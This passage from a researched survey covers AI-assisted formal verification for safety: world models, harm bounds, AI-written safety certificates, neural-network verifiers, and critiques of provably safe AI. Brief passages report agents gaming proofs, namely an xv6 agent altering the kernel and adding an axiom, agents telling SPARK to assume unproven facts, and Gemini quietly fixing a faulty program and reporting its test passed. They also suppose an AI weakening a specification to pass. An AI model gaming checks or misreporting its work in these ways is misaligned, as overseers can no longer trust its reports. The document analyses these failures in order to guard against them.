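Physics is another source of world models, since many of its laws are already known and only need to be written in a formal language. *HepLean* (2024) started a Lean library for high energy physics that builds on Mathlib. It cites earlier work that formalized results from thermodynamics and the study of motion in Lean.

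Mathlib has no laws of nature. *Lean4Physics* (2025) points out that mathematics can begin with pure definitions, while physics rests on rules derived from experiments. Its library, PhysLib, therefore begins with a system of units, so that Lean can distinguish lengths, times and plain numbers.

Translation can lose the physics even when the proof is valid. *FormalScience* (2026) gives an example from quantum mechanics, the formula

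N = ½(q − ip)(q + ip)

where q and p stand for position and momentum. In quantum mechanics, these are operators, and their order matters: in suitable units, qp − pq = i. Multiplying out the brackets therefore gives N = ½(q² + p²) − ½. The Lean version declared q and p to be complex numbers, whose order makes no difference, so the final −½ disappears. That half is the energy a quantum oscillator keeps even in its lowest state. The kernel cannot object, because the algebra is correct for complex numbers. In another example, about the definition of potential energy, the Lean version left out the integration altogether.

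These projects have no simulated environment or prediction score. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) explains that it takes "additional scientific judgment and empirical evidence" to decide whether the definitions, assumptions and approximations fit reality.

### Why accurate predictions can leave gaps

The corridor program fits every record. It also predicts that moving right from square 3 leads to square 4, a move the player has never tried. There may be a pit there. Testing the program on held-back records would not reveal it, because none of the records include that square. A safety guarantee needs coverage, meaning that the model's predictions must be correct, or at least cautious, in situations nobody has observed.

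*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how a test can miss a rare rule even when the rule could appear in recorded data. In a small war game, the side with more pieces wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides only 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent planners, because they steer towards positions where it matters. A program without the rule scored 100 percent on a test of random games and was right about at least 98 percent of the positions its own planner visited. The planner won 40 percent of its games, while a player as good as its opponent would have won about 50 percent.

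If a fraction r of random games involves the rule, the chance that none of N independent test games involves it is (1 − r)^N. The expected harm is this chance multiplied by the harm caused by not knowing the rule.

| Share of random games with the rule | Chance that 5 games miss it | Chance that 100 games miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 88% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 99% |

So a test of 100 games would usually catch the war-game rule but would almost never catch a rule that affects one game in ten thousand. A safety-critical event may well be that rare.

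More examples did not help in these experiments. The GPT-5 family models encoded the rules in the description but failed to infer the missing one, even from examples chosen to show it. A few months later, Schema's agents, using newer models and choosing their own experiments, worked out many unstated rules, so this failure is not a general limit. The GPT-5 study has one author, and some of its programs contain faults inserted by hand, but the formula does not depend on either point.

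Changing which games the test used worked better. In a second game, built for the purpose, a faulty function passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a planner that knew the true rules, and the new test exposed the fault. Such a planner is easy to write for a board game, but for an industrial plant it would require a correct world model, which is what the test is meant to help produce.

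Testing can give a valid but limited bound on the error rate. If N independent checks find no error, then with confidence 1 − δ the error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/N. For 1,000 checks and 95 percent confidence, that is 0.3 percent per step. By the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, a run of 1,000 steps at that rate has only about a 5 percent chance of being free of errors. The bound also applies only while future steps resemble the tested ones, and they no longer do when a planner steers toward unusual situations or the weather changes.

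Accuracy scores also give no credit for over-approximation. A cautious corridor model would predict "square 4, a wall or a pit", which a test requiring the exact next state would mark as wrong. Systems built to win games are often optimistic instead. WorldCoder prefers programs in which some plan reaches the reward, because this encourages the agent to explore and find out whether the plan works. That is sensible in a game that restarts after each failure. PoE-World assigns some probability to outcomes its programs did not predict, but then adds learned constraints that rule out supposedly impossible scenes. These constraints raised planning successes in Montezuma's Revenge from two to five out of nine, while accuracy hardly changed. If a constraint were wrong, however, the model would exclude something that can happen.

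### Cautious bounds over many models

A good reply to these objections is that nobody has to rely on a single program. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues develop this idea mathematically in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They start with a set of theories about the world, each with a prior weight, and update the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive, so theories that predicted the data well gain weight. Unlike the small programs in PoE-World, each theory describes the whole world, and its weight expresses how plausible it is.

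The argument needs one fact about the true theory, whose prior weight we can call P*. Chance can make the truth look bad for a while, but with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never falls below δP*, however long the data continue. This leads to a bound on the true probability of harm from an action:

true harm ≤ the largest value, over all theories i, of (weight of i now) × (harm according to i) / (δP*)

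The bound holds because the true theory is one of the candidates, even if nobody knows which one. Its current weight is at least δP*, so its entry in the list is at least as large as the true harm.

A second version discards any theory whose weight falls below a cut-off α, where α is less than δP*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is never discarded, so the true harm is no greater than the worst harm that any remaining theory predicts.

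In the corridor, suppose one theory has ordinary floor at square 4, with weight 0.9, and another has a deadly pit there, with weight 0.1. Both fit the records equally well, so the records don't change the weights. With δ = 0.05 and P* at least 0.1, the cut-off could be 0.004. The pit theory is above it and is kept, so the bound does not show that moving right is safe. If a camera image then reduces the pit theory's weight to 0.001, the second version discards it and allows the move. The first version still gives a harm bound of 0.001/0.005, or 20 percent. Both versions handle the unvisited square much better than the single program did, because missing evidence makes them more cautious.

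The guarantee assumes that the true theory is in the set. If both theories had ordinary floor at square 4 and differed only on its colour, the bound would allow a step into the pit. Similarly, a set of tank models that all limit the inflow to 1 unit would not cover a storm that exceeded this limit.

A larger set reduces this danger but weakens the bound. With a million equally weighted theories and δ = 0.05, the cut-off has to be below 5 in 100 million, so a far-fetched theory that predicts disaster can block an action until there is a great deal of evidence against it. Somebody also has to define harm within each theory and calculate the weights for a set too large to list.

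Language models could help by proposing theories, including unusual ones that an engineer would not think of. The results with games are somewhat encouraging because Schema's agents found rules that nobody had described to them. But they usually found a rule after it had caused an unexpected result, and the bound protects against a pit only if the set includes a theory with a pit before the player takes the step.

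## AI-written safety certificates for controllers and neural networks

Even with a correct world model and safety specification, a system still needs a certificate. The tank's certificate was the band [0, 7], which an engineer could find by trying a few intervals. A drone or a power grid has many quantities that change together, and its certificate is usually a function of all of them. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to propose such functions, and solvers and proof assistants to check them.

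### Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and supermartingales

A system's state is a list of numbers, such as a drone's position, tilt and speed, and the length of the list is the system's dimension. A continuous-time world model gives the rate at which each number changes, written x′ = f(x).

A Lyapunov function shows that a system is stable, meaning that it stays close to a resting point if it starts close enough. With the resting point at 0, a function V must meet these conditions:

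- V is 0 at the resting point and positive everywhere else.
- V grows without limit as the state moves away from the resting point.
- V′ = ∇V · f(x) ≤ 0, so V never increases as the system moves.

If V′ is negative everywhere except at the resting point, the system also returns to that point from any start. Take the system

x′ = −x + y,  y′ = −x − y

and try V = x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. Then

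V′ = 2x·x′ + 2y·y′ = 2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2(x² + y²)

The xy terms cancel, and the result is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the system always returns there. The result also equals −2V, so the distance from the origin shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each unit of time. A system that starts at (3, 4), at distance 5, is within 0.04 of the origin after five units. The proof does not require working out the system's path, which is a spiral.

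A barrier function B shows that a system never enters an unsafe region:

- B ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- B < 0 at every unsafe state.
- B′ > 0 wherever B = 0.

The system cannot reach an unsafe state, because B would have to fall through zero on the way, and B is always rising when it equals zero. In the same example, B = 2 − x² − y² proves that a system starting within distance 1 of the origin never reaches distance 2. If the world model moves in steps, the condition on B′ becomes "if B ≥ 0 now, then B ≥ 0 at the next step". The tank's band can be written as a barrier function of this kind, B(x) = x(7 − x), which is at least 0 exactly when the level is between 0 and 7.

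When a system is partly random, a certificate can often only bound the probability of harm. A supermartingale is a function M of the system's state that never increases on average as the system runs. If M is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of M at the start.

Suppose a tank's level rises by 1 each hour with probability 1/3 and falls by 1 with probability 2/3, until the tank empties or overflows at level 10. The function M(x) = 2^(x−10) equals 1 at level 10. Each step doubles M with probability 1/3 and halves it with probability 2/3, so its average after the step is (2/3)M + (1/3)M = M. The chance of overflow from level 3 is therefore at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.78 percent. The exact figure is 0.68 percent.

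### Why guessing suits AI

Aleksandr Lyapunov published his method for proving stability in 1892. Later mathematicians proved that large classes of stable systems must have a Lyapunov function, but their theorems don't show how to find it, and nobody has found a general method since. Checking a guess is much easier. A solver searches for a state that violates the required inequality, and if none exists, the guess is right.

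A wrong guess can look as plausible as a right one. For the system above, V = x² + 10y² is also zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. But at the point (−4, 1), x′ = 5 and y′ = 3, so V′ = 2·(−4)·5 + 20·1·3 = 20, and V is increasing. That point refutes the guess and shows the guesser where it fails. An unreliable guesser is therefore useful here, as in theorem proving, because its wrong guesses can be caught.

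Checking has limits too. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) point out in *BarrierBench* that no algorithm can decide safety for every system, even when the motion follows very simple rules. Solvers can also run out of time on correct answers. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, gave two solvers a set of Lyapunov functions known to be correct. One solver failed to finish within ten minutes on 17 percent of them and the other on 10 percent, but neither rejected any.

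### A transformer trained on answers first

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to read a system's equations and write a Lyapunov function for it. Training required a million solved examples, which did not exist, so the researchers created them by choosing each Lyapunov function first and then constructing a system for which it works.

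The system in the worked example can be built this way from V = x² + y², whose gradient is (2x, 2y). Multiplying the gradient by −½ gives x′ = −x and y′ = −y, which makes V fall. Adding motion at right angles to the gradient, such as (y, −x), does not change how fast V falls. The sum is the example's system, x′ = −x + y, y′ = −x − y. Without the sideways motion, the transformer could recover V just by integrating the equations. The researchers also simplified the finished equations to remove traces of the construction.

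A network trained this way might only learn to undo the construction. To test this, Alfarano and colleagues gave the transformer random polynomial systems for which a conventional solver had found Lyapunov functions. It solved 73 percent of them, compared with 99 percent or more of new systems built backwards. Adding 300 examples of a related, easier problem to the million training examples raised its success rate on the random systems from 73 to 83 percent.

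They then tested the transformer on random systems with no known Lyapunov function. It found one for 10.1 percent of the systems with two to five polynomial equations, compared with 2.1 percent for the best existing tool. For systems of two or three equations containing functions such as sines and exponentials, it succeeded on 12.7 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for the best existing tool. These low percentages are a poor measure of how often the transformer misses a function that exists, since many random systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function.

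For polynomial systems, the checker tried to write −V′ as a sum of squares, such as 2x² + 2y², which cannot be negative. For non-polynomial systems, it combined a numerical search with a solver that covered only a chosen ball around the origin, so those results are weaker than a proof for every starting point.

### General language models and barrier functions

A year later, researchers no longer had to train a special model. Taheri and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for barrier functions for 100 systems with one to eight dimensions. For 68 of them, the model also had to design the controller. Their program first tests each guess at 5,000 sample states, which removes most bad guesses with little computation, and then runs a solver on the rest. It returns any violation to the language model, which tries again. The model can also use its earlier solutions to similar systems.

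Claude solved 41 systems from a single prompt and 90 with the full procedure, while GPT-4o solved 17 and 46. Some solver checks may have covered a slightly different system, because the program could replace functions such as sines with polynomial approximations that the solver can handle.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) removed such approximations in *LLM2Cert*. They collected 105 systems and required a proof of the exact conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol gets up to five guesses per system, and it writes a Lean proof when the solvers fail or can't handle a condition. The program fixes the statement first, lets the model write only the proof, and rejects any `sorry` or added axiom. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions imply stability or safety.

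One of their systems has two state variables and two controls, u₀ and u₁:

x₁′ = x₂ + u₀

x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The system starts within distance 0.6 of the origin. It must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2), and each control must lie between −1 and 1. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,  u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²),  u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)

Solvers quickly confirmed three conditions:

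- The controls never exceed 0.5 in size, so they stay within their limits.
- B is at least 0.64 at every starting state.
- B is negative throughout the unsafe disc, whose nearest point is about 1.8 from the origin.

The remaining condition is that B rises everywhere on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. It contains a cosine, and the only solver that could accept it ran out of time. The language model's first two Lean proofs failed because of a wrong name and a wrongly applied lemma, and its third passed. The idea is short enough to follow by hand. On the circle,

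B′ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

The first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂², which is 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most 0.5 in absolute value, so the next term is at least −0.7. The cosine term is never negative, so B′ is at least 0.3.

That margin also gives some protection against errors in the world model. On this circle, an extra push in any direction changes B′ by at most twice the push's speed, so the barrier holds if the push is slower than 0.15 but may fail if it is faster.

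Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of the 105 systems, 63 on the first attempt and the other 18 after feedback and repair. Successful runs took about eight minutes on average.

| Work | Source of the guesses | Dimensions | Verified | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarano and colleagues | Specially trained transformer | 2 to 5 | 10.1% of random polynomial systems | Sum-of-squares solver |
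| Taheri and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 to 8 | 90 of 100 | Solvers, sometimes after approximation |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 or more in 25 of the systems | 81 of 105 | Solvers and Lean, exact conditions |

The success rates are not comparable, because the systems and conditions differ, but two results from Cao and colleagues are closer to a direct comparison. They solved eight of the ten systems left unsolved by the earlier procedure with Claude. They also ran five older methods on the 51 systems those methods could handle. Together, the older methods verified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates passed the exact conditions. The new procedure verified 40.

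Lean mattered most where the equations contained functions such as cosines. Of the 81 final certificates, solvers alone could verify all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40. Still, solvers settled 253 of the 296 separate conditions, so most of the guarantee depends on trusting solvers rather than Lean's kernel.

Larger systems remain harder. Cao and colleagues verified 66 of 80 systems from the literature, but only 15 of the 25 they added, most of which have five or more dimensions. A chemical plant, by comparison, can have thousands of changing quantities. The method also deals mainly with systems without randomness, so it does not yet produce the supermartingales that many real guarantees would need.

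### Proofs about a neural network

The controllers in these experiments are short formulas, but the controller of a robot or a car may be a neural network with millions of parameters. A proof must then cover what the network does for every input in some range, not only the tested inputs.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons both copy it. If the output is the first neuron minus the second, it is always 0. But the method records only that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so it gives an output range of −1 to 1. Splitting the input range into ten equal parts narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. With six inputs, splitting each range into ten parts produces a million cases.

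Better tools record how each neuron depends on the input, which gives the exact answer here. They still have to approximate neurons that are active for some inputs and inactive for others, and when the approximation is too loose, they split the problem into cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools have converged on this approach, run on graphics processors. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the 2025 competition, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

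| Network in the 2025 competition | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller and Lyapunov function | 275 | 6 | V falls throughout a region of states |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system stays safe from every state the certificate allows |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences keep the right label |
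| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the label |

The table lists the networks that people entered as problems, whether or not any tool solved them. Even the largest is small beside a modern language model. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16, and some open-weight models now have about a trillion. Developers of the leading closed models usually keep the models' sizes secret. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the 2026 competition used the same standard formats for networks and specifications.

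Size is only part of the gap, because the properties in the table also differ in strength. For the image classifiers, each proof covers only small changes to one picture. For the control tasks, a proof covers every state in a bounded region, as a safety certificate requires, but those networks have at most a few thousand parameters. Designers also change networks to make them easier to verify. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

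The sentence classifier is the closest of these to a safety filter for a chatbot. One version recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers wanted to specify that rewording a sentence must not change its label, so they generated variants of each sentence, converted each variant to a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A verifier can prove that the network labels every point in the box correctly. However, the box may not contain every rewording of the sentence, and the proof does not cover the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. This is a specification problem, which a faster verifier would not solve.

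A proof about a network also has to cover the system the network acts on. Sasaki et al. distinguish open-loop properties, which concern the network's output for a given input, from closed-loop behaviour, in which the output affects the next input. A steering network could output a reasonable angle for every camera image and still make the car swing wider and wider. The drone and control problems in the table therefore include a model of the motion. For the drone, that model is a small neural network trained to approximate the known equations, so the proof applies to those equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

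Network verifiers are large programs, and they have bugs. In the main part of the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, and the worst of them did so 55 times. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that worked on one kind of hardware but failed on another because of rounding. A theorem about exact arithmetic may therefore be slightly wrong about the network as it runs on a chip. Kaulen and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's tactics already do.

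### Compact proofs of model behaviour

Network verifiers treat a network as a long calculation and use no explanation of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross and colleagues, 2024) uses them to shorten proofs.

Their networks are very small one-layer transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest. A simple way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. Suppose instead that the explanation is that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it. Then, to a first approximation, the proof can check that attention is higher for the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 ordered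 pairs, and that copying works for each of the 64 numbers. The rest of the proof bounds how far the network departs from the explanation.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes a network's parameters and an explanation of how the network works, then returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A good explanation allows a short proof of high accuracy, while a wrong or vague one gives a low guarantee or needs a long calculation. Researchers can therefore also use the method to grade explanations, which they otherwise tend to judge by less exact tests.

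The main obstacle is noise. A trained network never matches its explanation exactly, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof could use. The proof therefore has to cover the worst case, in which the deviations all add up, although in practice they mostly cancel. With more layers, this worst-case error grows until the guarantee is useless.

Later researchers have proved useful bounds for networks that do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and similar operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes the difficulty of writing these proofs, so far done by hand, as the key bottleneck for larger models. Language models that write thousands of lines of Lean could presumably do much of this work, but they would not remove the accumulated error, which comes from the network itself.

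Related methods prove narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention for all small changes to an input, for example that the same few words keep receiving the most attention. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) mentions another method, which finds a part of a network that provably behaves like the whole over a range of inputs. It says this method and compact proofs still work only on small models.

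A bound on accuracy is also a weak safety guarantee, because it applies to an average over a chosen set of inputs, while a barrier function covers every state in its region. A network with a proven accuracy of 99.9 percent may still fail on one input in a thousand, and an attacker can look for those inputs.

### Which parts AI has written

None of the work described so far uses AI to write the world model, the safety specification and the certificate for the same acting system. The closest examples each do part of this.

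| Case | World model | Safety specification | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | People | People | Language model, which also designs controllers |
| Drone in the 2025 competition | Neural network trained on known equations | People | Trained neural network |
| The xv6 operating system | Official processor model and the researchers' additions | Researchers | Agents, following the researchers' plan |
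| Schema's game-playing agents | Language model | None | None, only a replay of past moves |

The British research agency ARIA is funding work on world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and certificates. Its *Safeguarded AI* describes languages in which people, and later AI systems, are to write all four. One project extends supermartingales to requirements about the order of events, such as recharging before the battery runs out. Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who also worked on *LLM2Cert*, leads another project, on certifying AI agents in the world.

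Existing certificate methods do not yet work with AI-written world models. The methods are designed for systems described by a few equations, whereas PoE-World's model of a single Atari game is thousands of lines long. Somebody would have to simplify such a program into a few equations and prove that the simplified version still allows everything the program does.

Joining the parts also creates a new opportunity to cheat. In *LLM2Cert*, the language model can change its guess after a failure but not the system's equations or the unsafe region. If one AI system wrote everything and was rewarded for finished certificates, it could lower the tank's inflow limit instead of finding a better valve, much as an xv6 agent altered the kernel to complete a proof. Developers could prevent this by finalizing the model and the specification before the search for a certificate begins and blocking the searching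 agent from editing them.

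## What researchers and funders concluded from the results

Before any of these results existed, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed in *Provably safe systems* that AI should write programs together with proofs that the programs are safe. People would control the specification and the proof checker, so that an AI system could not pass the check by changing it. Since then, the debate has mostly been about whether people can write a good enough specification and describe the physical world accurately enough.

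### The argument for proofs written by AI

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a program of about 300 lines can check any proof in Metamath, an older proof system. Even a very intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, so people can use its proofs without trusting the system. They imagine DNA synthesisers, drones and AI chips that act only after checking a proof that the action follows agreed rules.

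The argument rests on five premises:

- The checker is sound, and the hardware that runs it resists tampering.
- AI can write complex programs and prove that they meet a specification.
- Researchers can extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to verify than the network.
- People can state precisely what they want to prevent.
- Engineers can model physical and social systems precisely.

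Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing a verified program into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving the code correct. In 2023 they called the last two "really hard". They wanted people to remain responsible for the specification, with AI helping to spot missing requirements. AI has since improved most at the steps they expected to be hardest. On the CLEVER benchmark, the strongest agents of 2026 were better at proving programs correct than at matching the intended specification.

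Researchers have made less progress in extracting algorithms from neural networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted the network into equivalent Python code, and his team then used Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. He calls this a toy example. Unlike addition, a large language model has no short specification or well-known algorithm.

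Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, don't rely on this premise. In their framework the AI can remain a black box, as long as its outputs pass a verifier's check against a world model. They point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well, so an understandable model of the world may be easier to build than an understandable AI. They consider world models, specifications and large-scale verification all difficult, and don't say which is hardest.

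They did expect AI to take over much of the proving, and thought developers could arrange this safely. An AI system could be trained only on mathematics and computer science, and its only action would be to add facts to a formal library, so it would have little information about the outside world and few ways to affect it. But the most successful provers of 2026 are general language models such as Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are trained on a great deal of information about the outside world. GPT-5.6 Sol has also helped to find a bug in Lean's kernel. A sound checker and a protected specification are therefore more important than they were in the original plan.

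Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee control of very capable AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, some sequence of events must violate any safety property that has no proof, and a powerful adversary may find that sequence.

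This is correct for a finite model, since one could in principle prove any true property by checking every state. But a device with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, so a system can be safe even if nobody ever finds the proof. The theorem also does not cover events that the model leaves out.

### Dickson's objections about the physical world

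Most critics dispute the premise about physical systems. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson writes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, about 40 percent of missions would still fail even with perfect software.

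Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their definition also accepts a bound on the probability of failure. They compare the problem to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Dickson anticipates this argument and replies that engineers treat such figures as estimates and do not call them guarantees. Part of this dispute is about what the word "guarantee" means. But Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim that a machine can be built so that it is physically impossible for it to violate its rules, and Dickson is right that nobody has proved anything like that.

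The new results mostly do not answer this objection, because a theorem prover does not measure anything. But when proofs take little effort, they can help show what to measure. Suppose the engineer who designed the tank does not know whether the inflow can reach 2 units or 3. An agent can attempt the proof for both. It succeeds for 2 and fails for 3, so the engineer learns that the maximum inflow is the number to measure.

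Dickson's second objection is that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. He argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, a verifier would have to simulate the virus in a human body for years. A state-of-the-art simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving that a virus is safe would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

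A reader replied to Dickson that this is a straw man, since the proposal was to check narrower questions. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues supports both readings. One passage suggests a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For a fixed list of pathogens, that is close to an ordinary program specification, and agents could probably write much of the proof today, but the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. Another passage describes an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a bound. Dickson's objection applies in full to that version.

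The third objection is that even a perfect theory of the body would need data about a particular body. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that nobody is likely to write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and very accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do and proving safety for all of it, as in the example of the pedestrian who may run in any direction. This works for a car, which can keep its distance, but not well for a chatbot that must never contribute to misinformation, another of Dickson's examples. If the model has to allow for anything readers might do with an answer, almost no answer can be proved harmless.

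In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with theorem proving, but he expected it to give major support with modelling only once it was far beyond human experts, if ever. Language models have since written accurate models of game worlds without being given the rules, which weakens that forecast. The Stacks and Fermat projects weaken it further for subjects with good textbooks, but it still holds for cells, plants and societies.

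His last objection is that it is hard to confirm that a proof applies to a particular machine. A buyer can recheck a proof about a DNA synthesiser on a laptop but cannot easily tell whether the synthesiser on the bench has the circuits that the proof describes. The user of a chatbot on a remote server cannot inspect anything. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but they list designing it among their unsolved problems.

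Recent work narrows the problem for software. The xv6 theorem is about finished machine code, so an owner could compare the code on a computer, byte by byte, with the code in the theorem. This check would not cover the chip that runs the code.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

A second criticism comes from people who write formal proofs. The essay *Lies, damned lies, and proofs* (2026) argues that formal code can be written as carelessly as any other code. Its authors work on AI-written verified software for security. They criticise how their own field is advertised but still expect it to succeed.

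Researchers give several examples of tests and proofs that fail to check what they were meant to check. They once gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program while copying it, ran the test on the corrected copy and reported that it passed. Similarly, someone might prove that a translation from Python to Lean preserves a program's behaviour, but assume that the program always stops. The theorem would then be useless for finding programs that run forever.

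Engineers also have to decide how much of a system a proof should cover. A proof about a reactor's controller could end at the source code, continue down through the compiler and the chip, or include the temperature of the reactor. Each added layer lengthens the statement that people have to review. Engineers often leave the lower layer unspecified, so that the proof holds however the temperature varies. But some claims depend on specific assumptions about that layer, and accepted assumptions can be wrong. For example, the standard description of memory does not allow for RowHammer, an attack in which a program accesses one area of memory so often that bits change in a neighbouring area.

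In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) adds that a model may replace the original question with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. He prefers models that display their reasoning, because he can see how they interpreted his question. Comparator is a much stronger defence, but it needs a trusted Lean statement, which someone asking a question in English doesn't have.

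One reader of the essay suggested avoiding translation by writing the software in Lean. The essay replies that most people who program with AI will keep using Python and TypeScript. Since then, lean-zip has shown that writing in Lean works for a real library, and the xv6 project has shown that theorems can instead be proved directly about machine code. Both took far less human work than such proofs used to, so translation is now a weaker objection for ordinary software, although the reactor's temperature is as hard to describe as before.

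The essay also warns that proof checkers can accept false statements. ACL2, an older proof assistant, lets users mark code as trusted, and the essay uses this feature to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. The developers of Agda, another proof assistant, had recorded 83 reports of proofs of false statements, nine of which were still open. The Lean bugs of July 2026 showed that this concern was justified. Checkers that come with proofs of their own soundness now address much of it, at least for Lean.

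### When the AI also writes the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to write the specifications, but a specification for a whole plant could be too long for people to write. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications by the safety they would provide, and one of the higher levels consists of parts that AI writes and people audit. But an untrustworthy AI system might write a specification that it could satisfy without being safe.

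In the same paper's definition of harm, every outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and the context supplies a default value. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the tank's fast valve floods the cellar, an outcome valued at 0.4, while a slower valve would have kept the cellar dry, an outcome valued at 0.9. The flood counts as harm if the default is 0.8 but not if it is 0.3. A dishonest author could therefore hide the harm by lowering that one number, and every proof would still pass.

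Dalrymple and colleagues reply that AI can also help people audit specifications. One system can criticise another's specification, or find cases that one candidate specification allows and another forbids. For the tank, one candidate might require only a level between 0 and 10, while another also requires a dry cellar. Only the first allows a level of 5 with a flooded cellar, so the owner can choose between them by deciding whether that case is acceptable, without reading any logic. This is a good method, but it works only if at least one candidate mentions the cellar.

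The experiments provide limited evidence here. In the CLEVER audit, the agents had no reason to cheat. Their specifications were usually sensible, and most mismatches arose because the English description was ambiguous. Elsewhere, agents that could not finish a proof did have a reason to cheat, and they added an axiom to the xv6 project and told SPARK to assume what they could not show. People caught both with the help of automatic reports. No similar report flags a default value that is too low, and the benchmarks do not measure how often a reviewer would notice one.

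People who build and fund the tools have come to similar conclusions about specifications. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, wants the verifier to check the answer and people to check the question, and thinks deciding what to ask is the part we may be unable to hand over. *Lies, damned lies, and proofs* describes tools that draw requirements out of people and test them as the best way forward. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, was more optimistic in February 2026. He suggested using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification, but this suits a compression library better than an industrial plant, because nobody can write a program that computes whether a plant is acceptable to its neighbours.

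### ARIA changes its plan

ARIA, the British research agency, had to decide how these developments should affect the budget of its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme began with a thesis published in February 2024 by David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI's outputs before anyone used them. ARIA hoped that, if this worked, governments and companies might agree to release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

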